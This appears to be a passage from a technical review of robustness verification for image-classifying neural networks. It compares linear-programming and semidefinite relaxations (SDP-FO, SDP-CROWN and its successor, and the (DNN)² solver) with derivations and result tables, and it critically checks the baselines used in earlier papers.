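The LP gave useful results only on the network trained to suit it. The SDP's results were within 9 points of the attack's on all three networks, although none of them was trained to suit this SDP. On the LP-trained network, the SDP certified slightly more images than the relaxation used in training.

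Some of the images that the SDP failed to certify may be vulnerable to a stronger attack than PGD. At the worst point PGD found, the correct class still led by an average of 4.5 on certified images, but by only 1.2 on the others.

On a 4-core CPU, the SDP took about 25 minutes per image and the LP about 5. At those rates, 1,000 images would take about 17 days with the SDP and 3.5 days with the LP.

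With these running times, running the LP first and the SDP only where the LP fails saves time only if the LP certifies more than a fifth of the images. This would cut the average time from 25 minutes to about 10.5 on the LP-trained network but raise it to 30 on the adversarially trained one.

Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, tested this idea on the two networks with one hidden layer. In one example, on the network with the gradient penalty, the combination cut the total time from 156 minutes to 72. It also raised certified accuracy from 22% with the SDP alone to 36%, while attacks showed that at most 48% could be robust. They attribute the increase to the SDP solver's frequent failure to converge, which makes a tighter relaxation of little use on the affected images. A small part of the increase could also arise because the basic SDP is sometimes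 looser than the LP.

### How SDP-FO avoids the large matrix

The interior-point solvers of 2018 could not handle convolutional networks because their memory use grows with the fourth power of the number of neurons. Dathathri and colleagues estimated that 10,000 activations would require about 10 petabytes. Their first-order solver, SDP-FO, works on the dual problem and never stores the matrix.

The two-neuron example shows what the dual looks like. At every real state of the network, z(z − a) = 0, so subtracting any multiple λ of this product from the objective changes nothing there. The objective z1 + z2 becomes

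z1 + z2 − λz1(z1 − a1) − λz2(z2 − a2).

Now let z1 and z2 take any values at all. The maximum over this larger set is an upper bound on the true maximum. For λ > 0, each neuron's part is a downward parabola in z, and its peak is (1 + λa)²/(4λ). Adding the two peaks, with a1 = x1 + x2 and a2 = x1 − x2, gives

1/(2λ) + x1 + λ(x1² + x2²)/2 ≤ 1 + λ + 1/(2λ).

The best choice, λ = 1/√2, gives 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41, which is the SDP's optimum. But every λ strictly between 1/2 and 1 gives a bound below 2.5, which is enough to verify the network. A dual solver can therefore stop as soon as its bound is tight enough for verification.

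A larger network has one multiplier for each condition on each neuron, and the inner maximum has no simple formula, so SDP-FO bounds it with an eigenvalue. It rescales each of the network's N activations, counting the inputs, to lie between −1 and 1, and collects them in a vector v with a leading 1. For fixed multipliers, the objective is c + ½vᵀMv, where the multipliers determine the number c and the symmetric matrix M.

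Let D be a diagonal matrix with one nonnegative number κ for each entry of v. If D − M is positive semidefinite, then vᵀMv ≤ vᵀDv, which is at most the sum of the κs because no entry of v exceeds 1 in size. The bound is then c plus half that sum. If D − M is not positive semidefinite, its smallest eigenvalue is −s for some s > 0. Adding s to every κ makes D − M positive semidefinite and raises the bound by (N + 1)s/2. Any choice of multipliers and κs therefore gives a valid bound, as long as they are all nonnegative.

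The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Compute lower and upper bounds on every activation by bound propagation, and use them for the rescaling.
2. Start with all multipliers at zero and set the κs by a formula.
3. Approximate the eigenvector that belongs to the smallest eigenvalue of D − M, using the Lanczos method. This method only needs products of the matrix with vectors, and automatic differentiation can compute each product with a few passes through the network.
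4. Hold the eigenvector fixed, differentiate the repaired bound with respect to the multipliers and the κs, and take a gradient step. Reset any that have become negative to zero.
5. Repeat, for up to 15,000 steps on fully connected networks and 150,000 on CIFAR-10 convolutional ones.
6. Compute the smallest eigenvalue exactly and report the bound that follows from it.

For a fixed number of Lanczos iterations, SDP-FO's memory use grows only linearly with the number of activations. Computing the smallest eigenvalue exactly in the last step matters for soundness, because Lanczos never underestimates that eigenvalue and its errors therefore make the bound look better than it is. On one CIFAR-10 network, the exact and Lanczos bounds differed by 0.14 on average, while the average gap between the verified bound and the attack was 0.60. The exact calculation took about five minutes, compared with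 0.1 seconds for Lanczos, so SDP-FO uses it only at the end.

Stopping a first-order method early loosens the bound, but apparently not by much. On ten MNIST images, SDP-FO's bound was on average 0.10 above the optimum that an interior-point solver found for the same relaxation. That optimum was 0.80 above the value that PGD reached. Most of the gap between SDP-FO's bound and PGD's value therefore came from the relaxation or from PGD falling short of the true maximum, rather than from the solver.

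### SDP-FO against the linear program

Dathathri and colleagues tested ten networks on 500 test images each. CNN-A and CNN-B are the convolutional architectures with about 10,000 and 20,000 activations. "Mixed" training averages the ordinary and adversarial losses. "Wide" means the training radius was 4.4/255, about twice the test radius. All results are percentages.

| Dataset and ε | Network and training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Verified by SDP-FO | Verified by the LP |
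|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | One hidden layer, gradient penalty | 97.6 | 86.4 | 85.2 | 39.5 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | One hidden layer, LP-based | 92.8 | 81.2 | 80.2 | 79.4 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Three hidden layers, adversarial | 98.4 | 93.4 | 91.0 | 26.6 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Two hidden layers, adversarial | 96.8 | 84.0 | 79.2 | 33.2 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | CNN-A, adversarial | 99.1 | 95.2 | 87.8 | 0.4 |
| MNIST, 0.05 | Two hidden layers, normal | 98.0 | 46.6 | 28.0 | 1.8 |
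| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-A, mixed | 74.2 | 53.0 | 39.6 | 5.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-A, mixed, wide | 67.8 | 55.6 | 47.8 | 26.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-B, adversarial | 80.3 | 64.0 | 32.8 | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-B, adversarial, wide | 72.0 | 62.0 | 46.0 | 20.4 |

The PGD and LP bounds left open whether the adversarially trained MNIST network was robust. SDP-FO verified 439 of the 500 images, while the LP verified 2. The network is therefore robust on most of these images, but the LP could not prove it. On the LP-trained network, the SDP verified only four more images than the LP.

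Training at a wider radius narrowed the difference between the methods but lowered ordinary accuracy. In an additional test, a CNN-A adversarially trained at the wider radius reached 40.0% with SDP-FO and 38.9% with the LP, although the two methods were run on different numbers of test images. The network's ordinary accuracy was only 56.4%.

The SDP's bounds can be loose even where they improve on the LP's. On the CIFAR-10 networks without the wide radius, SDP-FO's verified accuracy was 13 points below the accuracy under PGD attack for CNN-A and 31 points below it for the larger CNN-B. SDP-FO verified fewer images for CNN-B than for CNN-A, even though CNN-B was more robust under attack. In preliminary experiments, Dathathri and colleagues saw the gap widen further with network size. They concluded that scaling up would require a better relaxation or a better optimizer, even though memory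 was no longer the obstacle. SDP-FO also did worse with larger perturbations. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, it verified 43.4% of images and the LP verified 0.2%, while accuracy under PGD attack was 80.0%.

The solver is also slow. On one P100 GPU, it took up to 15 minutes per instance for the fully connected networks and up to 3 hours for the convolutional ones, though most instances finished sooner.

Apart from tightness, the SDP has the advantage that its objective may contain squares and products, which a linear program cannot handle without a further relaxation. Dathathri and colleagues used such an objective to verify the decoder of a variational autoencoder, a network that turns a short code into an image. The property required the squared distance between the decoded image and the original to stay below a limit when the code changes. Interval arithmetic verified half the test images at a radius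 of about 0.01, and SDP-FO did so at about 0.5.

### Was the linear program a fair baseline?

The LP certified none of the images on the adversarially trained three-layer network in Raghunathan and colleagues' 2018 experiments, and 26.6% in Dathathri and colleagues' 2020 experiments. The network appears to be the same in both, since the layer sizes match and Dathathri and colleagues state that they took the trained weights from Raghunathan and colleagues.

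The choice of test images can't explain the difference. If the LP could certify about a quarter of images, it would almost never fail on every image in a random sample of 1,000. The stated input limits don't explain it either, since both papers describe a plain box of radius ε around the image.

Pre-activation bounds are a more promising explanation. In 2018, both the LP and the SDP used bounds from interval arithmetic, which become very loose over three hidden layers. Raghunathan and colleagues chose these bounds for the LP so that both methods would start from the same ones. This made the comparison of relaxations fair, but the LP could have done much better with tighter bounds. Dathathri and colleagues do not state which bounds their LP used. If those bounds came from CROWN or from further LPs, a large improvement would not be surprising.

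But these bounds cannot fully explain why the LP's results changed, because the result also changed on a network where the bounds make no difference. For the network with the gradient penalty, the LP certified 3% of images in 2018 and 39.5% in 2020. That network has a single hidden layer, so even interval arithmetic gives exact bounds.

One possible explanation is pixel clipping, which excludes pixel values below 0 or above 1. For a black pixel at ε = 0.1, clipping halves the range from [−0.1, 0.1] to [0, 0.1], and most of an MNIST image is black. Neither paper mentions clipping. If only the 2020 experiments used it, the LP's input set would have been much smaller in those experiments. The SDP's result on the same network also rose, from 80% to 85.2%, which is consistent with this explanation.

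The SDP results on the three-layer network with interval bounds fit the clipping explanation less well, since the certified share barely changed, from 82% in 2018 to 83.0% in 2020. Clipping should have raised that share too, unless the first-order solver loosened the bound about as much as the smaller input set tightened it. One of the LP implementations may also contain a mistake. I would treat the jump from 3% to 39.5% as unexplained.

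The 2020 paper is also inconsistent about which bounds SDP-FO started from. The main text says CROWN bounds, while an appendix says the main experiments used interval arithmetic. For the three-layer network, the appendix gives 83.0% with intervals and 91.2% with CROWN. The main table has 91.0%, so it probably used CROWN. If the LP used only interval bounds, part of the SDP's lead on deeper networks came from better starting bounds.

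The 2020 figure for "the LP" can be checked independently on the network with two hidden layers, which came from Salman and colleagues. On all 10,000 test images at ε = 0.1, their greedy method certified 28.7% and LP-ALL certified 38.4%. The 2020 figure, from 500 images, is 33.2%, about halfway between. Its sampling error is about 2 points, so "the LP" was probably an exact final LP with propagated bounds, not LP-ALL.

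On the same network, the fairest comparison available is 38.4% for the best possible triangle LP against 79.2% for SDP-FO. The image samples differ, but accuracy under PGD was almost identical in both papers. The unfavourable choice of LP therefore lowered the LP result by about 5 points here, and the SDP still led by about 41 points.

The figure for the exact solver also needs correcting. Dathathri and colleagues list a verified accuracy of 34.4% for mixed-integer programming on this network, taken from Salman and colleagues, but 34.37% was the solver's upper bound on the robust *error*. The solver proved 65.63% of the images robust within its one-hour limit. SDP-FO's 79.2% is still higher, but by about 14 points instead of 45.

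No such check exists for the most striking result, the 0.4% on the convolutional MNIST network. Salman and colleagues ran LP-ALL on ten images with a similar network, also adversarially trained, and certified an average radius of 0.086. That is close enough to 0.1 to suggest that LP-ALL might have verified noticeably more than 0.4%, though it gives no reason to expect anything near 87.8%.

### Why boxes are a poor fit for ℓ2 perturbations

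All these results use the ℓ∞ ball, a box that limits the change to each input separately. An ℓ2 ball limits the Euclidean length of the whole change to ρ. Researchers often use ℓ2 balls for changes to the latent code of a generative model, such as a shift in lighting. The case for semidefinite methods is stronger for ℓ2 balls, because they constrain the inputs jointly.

A single layer shows how much a box can lose. Suppose the pre-activations of n neurons fill a ball of radius ρ around zero, and we want to bound the sum of the outputs. Each pre-activation ranges from −ρ to ρ, so the upper edge of each triangle is z ≤ (a + ρ)/2. Adding the edges bounds the total output by half the sum of the pre-activations plus nρ/2. Over the ball, the pre-activations add up to at most ρ√n. The bound is therefore

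(ρ√n + nρ)/2.

For 100 neurons and ρ = 1, this bound is 55. The true maximum is ρ√n, or 10, which the network reaches when all the pre-activations are equal. The verifier used the ball when it maximized the sum of the pre-activations, but the bound is still loose because each line had to hold over the whole box, including the corner where every pre-activation equals ρ. That corner is √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface.

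Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, keep the slope of the line and recompute its constant for the ball. In the example, the slope is 1/2, and the amount by which a neuron's output exceeds a/2 is |a|/2. For any λ > 0,

|a|/2 ≤ λa²/2 + 1/(8λ).

The squares of the pre-activations add up to at most ρ², so the sum of the right-hand side over the neurons is at most λρ²/2 + n/(8λ). The minimum of this expression over λ is ρ√n/2. The constant therefore drops by a factor of √n, from nρ/2 to ρ√n/2, and the total bound becomes ρ√n. For the 100 neurons, the total bound falls from 55 to 10.

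The general formula comes from the dual of an SDP relaxation of one layer. An ordinary SDP needs about n² variables for a layer of n neurons, while this bound adds only one parameter, λ, to bound propagation. A verifier can optimize λ and the α-CROWN slopes together by gradient steps. Chiu and colleagues prove that the constant is essentially the best possible when the ball is centred at zero, and that the improvement is at most a factor of √n.

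Their largest test was a CIFAR-10 network with about 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters, at an ℓ2 radius of 8/255:

| Method | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|
| α-CROWN | 2.5% |
| β-CROWN, with branch and bound | 5.0% |
| BICCOS, with branch and bound and cuts | 6.0% |
| Product of the layers' Lipschitz constants | 47.5% |
| SDP-CROWN | 63.5% |

The fourth method multiplies the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a change, and checks whether the result could close the gap between the classes. This very simple method takes almost no time, yet it beat the leading bound-propagation tools by more than 40 points. Splitting neurons into cases hardly helped those tools, even with up to 289 seconds per image, while SDP-CROWN took 73 seconds. The network was far too large for a full SDP solver.

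The success of the simple method is also a reason for caution about the benchmark. The method only works when the product of the constants is small, and training had kept it small in all the benchmark's networks, so none of them were verification-agnostic.

### Networks without a small Lipschitz constant

SDP-CROWN works much less well on ordinary networks. It encloses each layer's possible pre-activations in an ellipsoid whose axes line up with the neurons. A weight matrix usually rotates and stretches an ellipsoid, so the method has to enclose the result in a larger, axis-aligned one.

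Suppose two neurons have pre-activations x1 + 0.1·x2 and x1 − 0.1·x2, with (x1, x2) in the unit disc. The possible pairs of pre-activations form a thin, tilted ellipse, and the two values never differ by more than 0.2. SDP-CROWN's rule encloses this ellipse in a circle of radius √2, which allows a difference of 2, ten times the true maximum.

In November 2026, Chiu and colleagues published a successor, affine-image SDP-CROWN, that keeps the tilted shape. It describes the pre-activations as all points Wx + b with x in the previous layer's ellipsoid. This description is exact in the first layer when the inputs form an ℓ2 ball. The new method also optimizes the slopes of the lines freely, whereas SDP-CROWN takes them from α-CROWN. Of the two kinds of loss described earlier, the new shape reduces the geometric loss and the free slopes reduce the functional loss.

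Using the tilted ellipsoid exactly would require a dense semidefinite constraint, so the method replaces that constraint with a stricter condition that is easier to check. A symmetric matrix is positive semidefinite if each diagonal entry is at least as large as the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. The method uses a scaled version of this test and optimizes the scaling too. The stricter condition on the dual variables can loosen the bound but cannot make it invalid. In a convolutional layer, two inputs interact only if they fall in the same small window, so most matrix entries are zero and a GPU can compute the sums quickly.

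They tested it on five networks trained without any limit on the Lipschitz constant. For these networks, the product of the layers' constants ranges from 325 to 1,132, and the simple Lipschitz method certifies nothing. All results are percentages, and "at most" is the accuracy under PGD.

| Network and training | ℓ2 radius | α-CROWN | Best earlier method | Affine-image SDP-CROWN | With branch and bound | At most |
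|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal | 0.15 | 3 | 42 | 69 | 86.5 | 98 |
| MNIST, adversarial | 0.25 | 0 | 33 | 90.5 | 96.5 | 98.5 |
| CIFAR-10, normal | 8/255 | 5 | 34.5 | 51.5 | 61.5 | 75.5 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 32/255 | 0.5 | 13.5 | 39.5 | 49 | 63.5 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial, wide | 32/255 | 0.5 | 14.5 | 37.5 | 42 | 53 |

The best earlier method was BICCOS on the CIFAR-10 network with ordinary adversarial training, and the original SDP-CROWN on the other four. The new method improved on these by 17 to 57.5 percentage points without branch and bound, and by 27 to 63.5 with it. Branch and bound is useful again once the bound on each branch is reasonably tight. The average running time with branch and bound was 7 to 49 seconds per image.

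The gains were modest on nine networks with a small Lipschitz constant, where the original ellipsoids were already nearly tight. Without splitting, the new method verified 2 to 11.5 percentage points more than the original SDP-CROWN. The largest gain was on a small fully connected network where BICCOS already did better than the original SDP-CROWN. Compared with the best earlier method, the gains were 2 to 4 points.

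The last two networks in the table come from the 2020 study of SDP-FO, but the results are not directly comparable because the two methods were tested on different sets of perturbations. An adversarially trained CNN-A had 39.6% verified accuracy after hours of SDP-FO at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, and the new method verified 39.5% in 25 seconds at an ℓ2 radius of 32/255. The corners of the ℓ∞ box for a CIFAR-10 image lie at a Euclidean distance of about 111/255 from the image, well outside the ℓ2 ball, while an attacker who changes only a few pixels can leave the box and stay inside the ball. Neither set contains the other, so the similar percentages are a coincidence. Chiu and colleagues derive a version of their bound for ℓ∞ perturbations but report results for ℓ2, so it remains unclear whether their method would beat the triangle-based tools on ℓ∞ perturbations.

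Their method is also limited to ReLU networks, and any error in one layer's ellipsoid carries over to the next layer. On the five networks in the table, they applied the tilted ellipsoid only to the first layer.

### A faster solver for the doubly non-negative relaxation

SDP-CROWN and its successor give up some of the SDP's tightness for speed. In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues instead looked for a faster way to solve the doubly non-negative relaxation, which is tighter than the basic SDP because it also requires every entry of the matrix P to be nonnegative.

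The (DNN)² solver writes P as YYᵀ, where Y has two columns. Any such product is positive semidefinite, so the solver doesn't have to enforce that constraint separately. Because Y has only two columns, the number of variables grows linearly with the size of the network instead of quadratically. In a scaling test on artificial networks, an interior-point solver ran out of memory at 11 hidden layers of 11 neurons each. (DNN)² was slower on the smallest networks, but its running time grew much more slowly.

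However, the problem in Y is no longer convex, so the solver may stop at a local optimum. This would be harmless in a search for attacks, but here it can make the bound invalid. Only the relaxation's global maximum is guaranteed to be an upper bound on the wrong class's lead. A local optimum can be lower than that maximum, and possibly lower than the network's true worst case. SDP-FO avoids this problem because every point it visits in the dual gives a valid bound.

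The value from (DNN)² is therefore a proven bound only if a second step confirms that it is the global optimum of the relaxation. This step looks for multipliers, one for each constraint, that satisfy the usual optimality conditions and make a certain matrix positive semidefinite. If such multipliers exist, the solution is globally optimal.

For the basic SDP, normally only one set of multipliers satisfies the optimality conditions, and checking it is quick. With the nonnegativity constraints, many sets can satisfy them, because many of these constraints hold with equality at the same time. The set that the solver returns may fail the test when another would pass, so Zhang and colleagues search all of them for the set that makes the matrix's smallest eigenvalue as large as possible. If that eigenvalue is zero or more, the bound is certified. If it is negative, the solution is not optimal,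 provided that the relaxation meets a standard regularity condition.

On 100 random networks with two inputs, ten hidden neurons and one output, (DNN)² matched the exact answer from a mixed-integer solver in 95% of instances, and the check confirmed those cases. On wider and deeper networks, (DNN)² found the relaxation's global optimum in 84% to 100% of instances, depending on the architecture. The check never approved a wrong solution, but in 0.075% of cases it failed to confirm a correct one because the search for multipliers timed out.

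That search is currently the bottleneck. It is an SDP of the same size as the relaxation that (DNN)² was meant to avoid solving directly. Zhang and colleagues solved it with an interior-point method in their experiments and leave a scalable version to future work. The solver can stop early, since any multipliers that pass the test are enough. For now, (DNN)² can produce a tight number quickly, but turning that number into a proof takes about as much computation as solving the relaxation directly.
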